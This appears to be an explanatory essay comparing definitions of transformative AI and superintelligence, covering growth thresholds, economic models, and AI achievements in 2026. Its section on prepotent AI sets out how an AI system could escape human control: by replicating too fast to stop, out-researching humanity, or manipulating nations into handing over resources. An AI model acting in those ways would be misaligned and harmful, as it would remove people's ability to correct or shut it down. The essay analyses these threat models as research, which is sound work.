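| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people can operate in ordinary language |
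| Radically transformative | All of that, and extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do the majority of economically relevant work |

Only the top level matches Karnofsky's definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" without a qualifier for the level below, AI on the scale of electricity. Electricity belongs to the second industrial revolution, which Muehlhauser explicitly treats as too small. An executive who predicts that AI will matter as much as electricity is therefore predicting transformative AI in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, but denying it, or at least not asserting it, in Karnofsky's. A reader who sees the term in a policy document usually has to guess from context which meaning is intended.

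The scheme's inventors acknowledge that their table has no row for a change that is extreme but narrow, because they chose cases in which breadth and extremity rise together. They also concede that surveillance and autonomous weapons may belong on a higher level, since surveillance could entrench authoritarian rule and autonomous weapons could lead to a war between great powers on an unprecedented scale.

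No single invention is a clear precedent for the top level. Steam power is a candidate, but historians disagree about how much it contributed, and both revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies that interacted with one another and with society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might still reach that level because "AI" names a method that produces a cluster of technologies, from language processing to robotics. If they are right, the world might go through the transition without anyone being able to identify one program as the transformative AI. Karnofsky's conditions allow for this, since they refer to AI systems in the plural.

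AI also does not have to reach the levels in order. Farming began with the domestication of plants and grew into a new way of life, whereas nuclear weapons transformed war but did not lead directly to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical change could come without a smaller one first as a warning.

### Growth as a threshold

Forecasters wanted a definition they could use in calculations. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) counts software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, provided that people used it wherever that was profitable. She used this definition to estimate when the computation needed to train such a system would become affordable, and her median estimate was 2052.

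Growth compounds, so a tenfold rise in the growth rate has larger consequences than it may seem to. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the doubling times given earlier follow from this formula. At 3 per cent a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years, in line with the 20 to 25 years for recent doublings in Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. At 30 per cent, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. After a decade, output is about a third larger at 3 per cent growth and almost 14 times as large at 30 per cent. In the 23 years that the slower economy takes to double, the faster one multiplies its output more than 400 times.

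The number ten comes from history. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) estimates that the industrial revolution raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700, so another tenfold rise would be at the lower end of a repeat. The second rise would be much larger in absolute terms, since going from 0.3 to 3 per cent adds 2.7 percentage points and going from 3 to 30 per cent adds 27. The historical analogy supports the multiple but gives no particular reason to think that growth of 30 per cent is possible.

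Growth is also a narrower measure than the definitions it stands in for, since it leaves out the shifts in power that Dafoe's definition includes. Even within the economy, national accounts may miss much of what AI does. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that a chapter by Coyle and Poquiz in the same volume shows gross domestic product (GDP) systematically leaves out things like free digital goods and better personalised services. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also objects that people could lose control of the outcome before growth changes at all.

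### The economists' thresholds since 2025

Economists took up the term in earnest in 2025 and have not agreed on a threshold. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed yearly growth of at least 30 per cent as one of several markers experts had proposed, and warned that any single indicator may lack a sharp boundary. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower bar. According to Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025), it defines transformative AI by a rise in the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it excludes growth that comes merely from adding workers or machines. Because the minimum is given as a range, the definition doesn't settle whether growth between 3 and 5 times the average qualifies.

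The same three economists edited the National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume that includes Jones's paper. Jones thanks them for suggesting a different target, a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. In his version, the progress can be in any outcome that research aims to improve, such as survival from a particular heart disease or the productivity of one industry or a whole economy. An AI that made cancer research ten times faster would meet the target in that field but might do little for total output.

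For the conference, Agrawal and colleagues described transformative AI as what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". This means millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster than any person. Contributors were asked to assume this capability and work out what would follow. That is a sensible assignment for economists, but the assumed capability is close to superintelligence, and whether it would transform the economy is the question they were supposed to investigate. Jones instead treats Amodei's geniuses as an input and transformative AI as an outcome that they may or may not produce.

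Rich countries have long had fairly stable growth in output per person, and workers have received a fairly stable share of income. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek say that AI may be transformative in the sense that it ends one or both of these patterns. They set no numerical threshold. An AI that moved a large part of national income from workers to the owners of machines would therefore qualify even if the growth rate did not change.

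In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) apply the word "transformative" to the effects in the most extreme of three scenarios for the years to 2030. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year, the workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Both of Trammell and Korinek's regularities stop holding, but growth is only half the 30 per cent threshold. The model attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. It also stops in 2030, so it doesn't show whether such growth would last, which matters if the test is a sustained acceleration.

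Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use similar thresholds. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, mentions definitions that require $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 per cent. The growth threshold comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. A single company could reach the profit threshold in a world that had otherwise changed very little.

Jones worries that setting the bar at a tenfold acceleration distracts from smaller changes that would still be momentous. He proposes a lower category, "Economically Meaningful AI", for accelerations of perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. His complaint about using growth rates to measure historical importance is reasonable, because a modest acceleration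 that lasts for several generations can change life more than a much larger one that soon ends.

| Threshold or scenario | What it measures | Yearly rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's definition | World output | 30%, if growth is now 3% | 2.6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP | 15% by 2030 | 5 years |
| Nadella's test for AGI | World output | 10% | 7 years |
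| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | Total factor productivity | 5.4% to 9%, if the historical average is 1.8% | 8 to 13 years |
| Jones's example of Economically Meaningful AI | Total factor productivity | 2.6% | 27 years |

The rows for productivity and for output are not strictly comparable, because output can also grow when firms add machines or workers. Even so, the thresholds differ enough that one economist could conclude that transformative AI had arrived while another, who required growth to treble, could look at the same statistics and disagree.

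Some researchers measure the change by work instead of growth. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, whether as one general system or many narrow ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires machines that can perform every economically valuable task better than people. This is nearly the same as the definition of high-level machine intelligence in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and the 2025 paper includes that survey's date of 2047 in its list of forecasts for transformative AI. The other dates in the list range from 2027 to 2040, but the forecasters were not all asked about the same event.

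AI could meet a definition of transformative AI based on work without meeting one based on growth. A RAND model compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace workers completely. Replacement adds an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, and RAND regards its results as an upper bound because they assume that the AI is safe and successfully deployed. Full replacement of workers would satisfy any of the definitions based on work, but an extra 3.8 points is far below the 27 needed for a tenfold rise in growth.

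### AI that does transform the world and AI that could

Some of these definitions require the change to happen, while others require only that the AI could bring it about. Karnofsky's rough definition refers to AI that "precipitates" a transition, which taken literally means that the transition takes place. Dafoe's uses "could lead to". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress the word "potential" at every level, because nobody can be certain in advance how much change a given system will cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes technology that "could usher in" an economic change like the industrial revolution, but with far greater speed and scope. Economists have added speed as a further requirement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute it to Karnofsky in their draft, but neither of his definitions sets a time limit.

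It is easy to confuse AI that could do most jobs with AI that already does them. Karnofsky's jobs condition requires AI to be capable of the tasks that make up most jobs. The Centre for Future Generations paraphrases this as AI that would account for the majority of jobs, which sounds like AI has already replaced the workers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* and *The Economics of p(doom)* differ in the same way. The first describes AI that transforms society by replacing workers, while the second describes machines that would automate all labour "if implemented".

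An advantage of the literal reading is that historians could check it. One drawback is the delay that Maas warned about. Another is that a program's status depends on events that have nothing to do with the program. If two systems were identical, but one was used everywhere and the other was permanently banned, only the first would be transformative AI. That is acceptable for a historian, but somebody who has to decide whether a new system needs special precautions can't wait for the outcome.

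A definition based on what a technology "could" do means little unless it specifies the circumstances. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that a government with enough money can already carry out widespread surveillance, and that this might permanently change the ability of authoritarian states to suppress dissent, but that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. Existing surveillance technology is therefore already narrowly transformative if judged by its potential, but if judged by its effects, it is narrowly transformative only where a government has used it to suppress dissent and the change can no longer be undone.

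Cotra's 2020 definition handles this better than the others because it specifies the circumstances. It is based on how fast the world economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. This excludes delays caused by habit or ignorance but still counts the costs of running the software. Some uncertainty remains, because profit depends on wages, energy prices and the law, so a tax or a liability rule could change whether the same software counts as transformative. Someone also has to estimate growth in a hypothetical world, and economists disagree widely about that. Cotra's later wording, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), drops the number. It describes AI "powerful enough" to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in research and development, which is closer to Karnofsky's condition about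 science and harder to test.

Open Philanthropy's use of the term falls in between. It put the chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that this meant a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would be more or less "locked in" by that year, though the impact itself might come later. On this reading, AI becomes transformative when the transition can no longer be avoided, which may be long before it shows up in the statistics.

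In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finishes a suitable program in 2030. By 2036 so many firms and governments depend on it that nobody could withdraw it, and in 2045 growth reaches 30 per cent. Cotra's 2020 test puts the arrival of transformative AI in 2030, Muehlhauser's puts it in 2036, and a literal reading of "precipitates" puts it no earlier than the transition itself. The 2036 date is probably the most important to anyone who wants to influence the outcome, but it is also the hardest to observe, because people at the time may not know that they have lost the chance to withdraw the program.

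## Whether either one implies the other

The isolated superintelligence and the cheap office program described at the start show that neither term strictly implies the other. How likely a real system is to meet only one of the definitions matters more for forecasting.

| | Transforms the world | Does not transform the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligent** | A system that outdoes whole research fields, and whose designs for cheap energy and new medicines companies build everywhere | The same system, sealed in a laboratory where nobody acts on its results |
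| **Not superintelligent** | An office program that nearly every employer adopts | AlphaGo, which beats every human at Go and does nothing else |

In the table, transformation means a change that actually happens. AlphaGo fits easily in the last cell. The related system AlphaFold is a less certain example, because better knowledge of protein structures might one day contribute to a very large change in medicine, even if AlphaFold never learned to do anything else.

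### Transformation without superintelligence

Karnofsky called transformative AI "for the most part" less restrictive than superintelligence and related terms. He reasoned that AI that met one of those terms' definitions could probably do most of the paid work of 2016, and so would probably, though not certainly, bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI need not meet any of those definitions, because AI might have that much effect by outperforming people in only a few fields.

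He suggested, for example, that AI might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. It might do this in a few very important sciences while remaining poor at other things. Or it might greatly extend surveillance by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data.

The general scientist is the least convincing of these examples of transformation without superintelligence. A machine that improved on human researchers in every science would already have much of the breadth that a superintelligence needs, although it could still fail to meet Bostrom's 1998 definition if it had poor social skills. The specialist is a clearer example. Karnofsky's own impression was that the technologies that might be transformative in principle include much better control over the human body, very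 cheap clean energy and radically improved manufacturing. If any of these would be enough, a machine that excelled in one science could transform the world while being useless at law, politics or conversation.

Surveillance does not require superhuman skill. A government that records every telephone call still needs people to listen to the recordings, and an AI that understands speech about as well as an inattentive clerk removes that need if it is cheap enough. It is harder to say whether the result would rival the industrial revolution.

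Karnofsky wanted a term that covered such cases for two reasons. First, the risks and benefits of narrower systems may differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, his forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 relied on there being many routes to it, some of which do not require machines to copy most of what a brain does. The chance that at least one route succeeds is at least as high as the chance that any particular route does, so a broader term generally permits a more confident forecast.

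A fall in price might be enough to make AI transformative, without any new ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Cognitive work that today's AI can do would become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", and they think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the trends last only another five years and the best models stop improving.

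Making AI cheaper could plausibly be transformative even with today's abilities, but the size of the effect depends on how much of the economy those abilities cover. The tasks that machines still could not do would become bottlenecks, so the change might not be as large as the first industrialization. Genewein and colleagues also allow that even AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

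### Many services in place of one agent

Many writers have imagined superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself and pursues long-term goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead describes the same abilities organised as "comprehensive AI services". In his model, a growing collection of systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, and some of them develop new services. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" is his model's counterpart to "general" in AGI. Agents still exist in this model, but as products that people order for particular purposes.

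Drexler argues that AI can progress rapidly without a self-improving agent, because advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The improvement takes place across laboratories and their tools, without any program having to rewrite itself.

Translation is his main example of a service that could be extremely capable and still bounded. A translator benefits from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but each job begins with one text and ends with another, and doing it well doesn't require the system to plan beyond that. A translation service also doesn't need the machinery for developing AI. Its makers can keep that machinery separate, test the service before they release it, and use what they learn from thousands of copies to improve the next version.

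Drexler's model is only partly a case of transformation without superintelligence. It removes the single agent, but Drexler still expects the services to reach a "superintelligent level" and eventually to cover nearly every task. No single service would then be a superintelligence, but the whole collection might be, since Bostrom's 1998 definition allows a network of computers to qualify and DeepMind's allows a collective of millions of instances.

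The period before that point is a better example. Companies could adopt AI services for accounting, programming, drug design and many other jobs, and the change could reach the scale of the industrial revolution while large gaps between the services remained. Drexler pictured these services as separate specialised systems, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. A weaker form of his argument still holds, because one general model can do many bounded jobs without having a goal that connects them.

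### From superintelligence to transformation

Karnofsky's claim that a superintelligence would probably be transformative relies on an argument about work, which has four premises:

1. A superintelligence can do most paid work.
2. It can do the work at a price that competes with human wages.
3. People allow it to do the work.
4. The economy can respond, so that cheap and plentiful work changes life as much as the industrial revolution did.

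Most definitions of superintelligence concern cognitive performance, so a machine could meet them without being able to do physical work. Many of the world's workers farm, build, clean, cook or care for people, so a superintelligence without robots might not be able to do most jobs. It is more likely to meet Karnofsky's alternative threshold, which is being able to do the jobs that account for half of the world's wages, because desk work tends to pay more.

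Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published an estimate of how much the economy would grow if machines took over only the work that can be done remotely. The economy would double in size in the most conservative scenario and grow more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the author considers more likely. The annual growth rate would depend on how long this took. If the doubling took ten years and came on top of ordinary growth of 3 per cent, the economy would grow by about 10 per cent a year. A tenfold increase over the same decade would mean about 30 per cent a year, which is the threshold in Cotra's definition. Automating remote work alone could therefore satisfy even a demanding definition, but only on the optimistic estimate and only if adoption were quick.

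*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also answers the objection about hands. AI systems could design factories and machines and manage the people who build them, and whoever automated manual labour could expect enormous rewards. Humanoid robots would be in high demand at first, because most equipment is designed for human workers. Genewein and colleagues caution that building things takes time, energy and materials however clever the designer is. Lack of a body therefore seems more likely to cause delay than to be a permanent barrier.

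A system can outperform everyone and still cost far more to run than the people it would replace. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls by three-quarters each year, a superintelligence that initially cost $1 billion to do one person's annual work would cost less than most salaries within a decade. That calculation may be too optimistic. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, and that in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

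However, the price premise is needed only if the transformation comes through jobs. A company would not pay $1 billion for a year of bookkeeping, but it might pay that much once for a workable design for cheap clean energy. Karnofsky's condition about science does not include cost. A very expensive superintelligence might therefore replace few workers and still transform the world through a handful of inventions.

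A superintelligence might not transform the world if the company that owned it withheld it or a government banned it. Withholding it from customers would not be enough, since the company could still use it to design products or better AI. A ban would have to hold wherever someone could build or copy the system. Genewein and colleagues list accidents, misuse, military or political abuse, and public backlash as possible reasons for a deliberate slowdown. They list commercial and political pressure, competition between countries, and the lack of effective global enforcement as factors against one.

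An institution that is allowed to use a superintelligence could still waste it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that a technology's effects depend much more on how organisations adopt it than on the technology itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies transformed naval warfare by using carriers as mobile airfields. The comparison is limited, though, because a superintelligence, unlike a carrier, could explain what it was useful for.

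Economic models can easily leave out the premise that governments will allow AI to automate work. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, includes several bottlenecks but not rules against automating certain occupations, which a later version might add. A forecast that omits such rules describes how AI could affect growth if governments allowed the automation.

**Economic response.** Suppose machines take over half of all working hours at no cost. If every product needs automated and human work in fixed proportions, the displaced workers can move to the remaining human work, and total output at most doubles. Machines would have to take over nine-tenths of the hours for output to rise tenfold. The gain is larger if companies and customers can switch towards whatever machines make cheaply, so Epoch AI's estimate depends on how easily remote work can substitute for other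 work.

Restrepo (2025) analyses the extreme case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work. Growth then follows the supply of computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero, although people may keep some supplementary work.

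*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges this by modelling physical tasks separately. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking across a room or handling objects, are hard for machines. In Restrepo's sense, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power has a ceiling, human labour can remain necessary because automating those tasks would take too much computing power, even though the amount is finite. If computing power grows without limit, the argument requires at least one essential physical task that no finite amount of computing power could automate.

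That last requirement is very demanding because it makes the task impossible for machines, not just difficult. So the objection is much more persuasive for the first years or decades of superintelligence than for the long run.

Even a large response may not show up in the usual statistics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that enormous gains in farm productivity shrank agriculture to less than 1 per cent of American GDP, because people did not want much more food when it became cheaper. If AI did the same to many industries, measured growth might stay modest even as factories and infrastructure multiplied.

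The argument needs all four premises, each of which is plausible. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, and it understates the chance of an eventual transformation, because most of the ways a premise could fail would only delay one until costs fell, companies built robots or institutions learned from their rivals. A lasting worldwide ban could prevent a transformation, since no level of machine ability guarantees that people will permit its use. Superintelligence without transformation is therefore more plausible as a temporary state, perhaps a long one, than as a permanent one.

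### How the answer depends on the definition

Definitions of transformative AI differ in how many of these premises they require.

| Definition of transformative AI | What a superintelligence needs in order to qualify |
|---|---|
| Dafoe: AI that "could lead to" radical change | Very little, as long as such a change is possible |
| Karnofsky's jobs condition | The ability to do most of the work of 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people |
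| Cotra, 2020 | Enough ability, at a low enough price, to make growth ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable |
| Karnofsky's rough definition, read literally | All four premises, if the change comes through work |
| Horowitz | Nothing could make it qualify |

Under Dafoe's definition, superintelligence almost automatically implies transformative AI. It is hard to see how an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain could lack the potential to radically change welfare, wealth or power. The sealed laboratory system qualifies because it needs only this potential and does not have to be released. Cotra's definition also mostly disregards whether people would allow a system to be used, but a superintelligence that was never profitable to run would not qualify. Under Open Philanthropy's later explanation, the impact need only be more or less "locked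 in", meaning that people can no longer prevent it. A lasting ban would therefore disqualify a superintelligence, but a slow economic response would not.

Horowitz rules the implication out by definition, since his transformative AI "falls short of achieving superintelligence". He cites a talk by Dafoe for the term, but Dafoe's own definition, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* reports it, sets no such limit. Under Horowitz's wording, a system that was transforming the world would no longer count as transformative AI once it became superintelligent. Little in his article depends on this, because it is about narrow AI. But the wording fits badly with his argument that adoption matters more than the technology, and a reader who first learned the term there would misunderstand most later forecasts.

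### Prepotent AI

Neither term separates a transformation that people could stop from one they could not. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be one that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if everyone agreed to try. Altering its course does not count as stopping it.

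Critch and Krueger describe prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI, and say their condition about impact roughly corresponds to Karnofsky's definition. Read literally, their condition is stricter, because it compares AI's impact with everything humanity has done to the Earth, while Karnofsky's definition compares it with a single revolution.

"Unstoppable" is also stricter than the practical irreversibility that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require at all their levels. Electricity meets their standard but fails the test for prepotence, because people could shut down the power stations if everybody agreed to. The office program also fails the test, because its users could delete it, however much they would regret it.

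A prepotent system does not have to be superintelligent. Critch and Krueger describe three kinds of ability that might be enough:

- **Technological autonomy.** The system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research. It might build other prepotent systems, or expand its own activities in ways that people could not resist, much as other animals cannot resist the spread of human industry.
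- **Replication speed.** The system copies itself and consumes physical resources too quickly for people to intervene. A virus can destroy a large organism in this way without being more intelligent than its host, because it only has to get past the immune system.
- **Social acumen.** The system manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's words, at a time of geopolitical unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust.

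Technological autonomy comes close to superintelligence, at least in science and engineering, but the other two are much narrower. Critch and Krueger's comparisons show only that such systems are possible in principle, which is all they are meant to show. People who noticed an AI spreading would try to work out how to stop it, while an immune system cannot study the virus or call for help.

Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence. They accept that a superintelligence could plausibly threaten human survival, but a system could do so with fewer abilities. They also think Bostrom's arguments for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable seem to assume it would behave roughly like a rational agent, which they prefer not to rely on. They define an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same owner. A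 network of Drexler's services could therefore be prepotent if nobody could shut it down, even if no service in it was an agent with long-term goals.

A system can also become prepotent after its release, if people deploy a transformative system that they could still withdraw and then lose that ability as it improves or spreads. Critch and Krueger treat this loss as equivalent to deploying a system that was prepotent from the start. If the system then makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans, they call it misaligned prepotent AI. A system can reach these stages at the same time but not in reverse order, because each category is a subset of the one before.

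Prepotence adds a test of control. The definition concerns what deployment would do, so it can apply to a superintelligence that is still confined to a laboratory and has changed nothing. It does not apply to an equally capable system that reliably shuts down when its owner tells it to, even if that system has already transformed the world. Two systems with the same abilities and the same effects can therefore differ in prepotence. They are hard to tell apart before deployment, and Critch and Krueger list failure to recognise prepotence by that point as one way a catastrophe could begin.

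The test also misses the case in which everyone except one person has lost control, because prepotence describes humanity as a whole losing it. Suppose a dictator controls an obedient superintelligence and uses it to make resistance hopeless. The system is not prepotent, because if every human agreed to stop it, the dictator would be among them and could turn it off.

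## The AI of 2026 tested against both definitions

AI has come closest to superintelligence in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s when they made their predictions in July, and in 2035 a week before the release. On 2 December Anthropic also settled the invariant subspace problem. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model built a counterexample, an operator on an infinite-dimensional space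 that maps no smaller closed subspace into itself except the trivial one.

OpenAI had already released solutions to 372 long-standing problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had set its model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9 per cent. The model solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

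### How far ahead AI is in mathematics

These results easily satisfy a definition that compares the machine with the best individual, at least for solving problems. No mathematician has settled hundreds of open questions across the whole subject in a few weeks.

Genewein and colleagues' standard is harder to meet because the machine must reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts and work about ten times faster. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) offers a rough check on the speed. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. Progress on those problems was therefore at least 68 times as fast as the profession's earlier average.

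The comparison somewhat favors the machines. People helped with some of the 32, and most mathematicians in those 34 years were working on something else, whereas the experts in the DeepMind test all work on the problem they are given. Open problems are also an odd test because they are, by definition, ones people have failed to solve. Solving them can show that a machine can do what people have not, but not how often it fails at tasks a good research group would manage.

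Mathematics also involves more than solving problems. Alpöge released no version of his proof that a person could read. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that mathematics involves asking "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians used to form new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If explaining results and choosing good questions count as separate domains, the evidence that AI greatly exceeds people in them is much weaker.

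### Breadth and reliability

Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text.

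*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models consistently struggle with things people see easily. Its 2,876 short visual questions cover skills from reading text in an image to visual tracking. The questions had to be easy for people, regardless of how well models did on them, so the weakness is not simply a result of choosing questions that models had failed. Neither test shows how often such gaps matter in ordinary work.

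Whether a gap of this kind disqualifies a system depends on the wording of the definition. MIRI requires a superintelligence to surpass people in "all" capacities, so a system with poor vision fails. Yudkowsky and Soares count only problems on which human performance can be substantially improved. Read literally, their definition excludes any visual task that people already do almost perfectly, so a machine could be bad at such a task and still qualify. They surely did not intend this, since they wanted to excuse a machine that can only draw with people at noughts and crosses, not one that loses to them.

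The drop from about 97 to 86 per cent counts against the word "reliably" in the DeepMind definition. It also matters for any work that a machine does unaided. If each step of a job has an independent 97 per cent chance of success, a ten-step job succeeds 74 per cent of the time and a twenty-step job only 54 per cent. Real errors are not independent, and a system that checks its own work will do better. Mathematics suits AI so well partly because Lean rejects a faulty step immediately.

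Other fields have no such checker. Defector's essay suggests arranging the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. AI succeeded first in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science because they are entirely deductive, while physics has to wait for experiments to distinguish between equally consistent theories. The essay mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) and still failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, since physicists have failed at the same task for decades, but the scale seems to describe the results so far well.

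Present systems therefore fail the requirement that a superintelligence excel in virtually all domains, even on a generous reading of "virtually". But their abilities extend beyond mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafting patches for them. This range is far wider than AlphaGo's. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless treat AGI as still to come, and allow that it may take longer than a few years.

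### Whether superintelligence has already arrived

Some writers in 2026 began to describe AI as superhuman without restricting the word to games. In August the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that AI was "genuinely entering superhuman territory in mathematics", though it denied that the subject had really fallen to machines. By December djbinder was calling the best systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Both claims concern only mathematics, so they are compatible with AI failing the breadth requirement for superintelligence. A claim that superintelligence has arrived would need either a definition without that requirement or evidence from many more fields.

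One reply to even the narrower claim is that people did part of the work. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the Riemann proof as an early case of "centaur science", in which a person and a machine discover together what neither could alone. Alpöge's own account partly supports this. He says he brought the work to the right setting, by analogy with a simpler one, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The reply is weaker against OpenAI's October results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to resolve the problem even if the problem was open.

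Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compared the news of the Riemann proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, when a weapon needs 90. He did not call the proof an example of superintelligence, but he worries that the same methods will make AI very good at anything with a definite test of success, including designing better AI. His prediction is about where these methods lead, so it could be right even though today's systems don't meet the definition of superintelligence.

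### Growth, work and profit

The economic figures for 2026 look much more ordinary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.2 per cent in 2026 and by 3.3 per cent in each of the following two years, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). At 3.2 per cent a year, output doubles in 22 years, about the same as in recent decades. The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 3.5 per cent, so growth is expected to be slightly slower in 2026, the year of the great mathematical results. War and expensive energy explain much of the slowdown.

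AI is already raising growth, but mostly because companies are spending so much to build it. Constructing a data centre adds to GDP before the centre does any useful work, so the investment boom is poor evidence of transformation. The OECD assumes in its forecast that AI will improve productivity by only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

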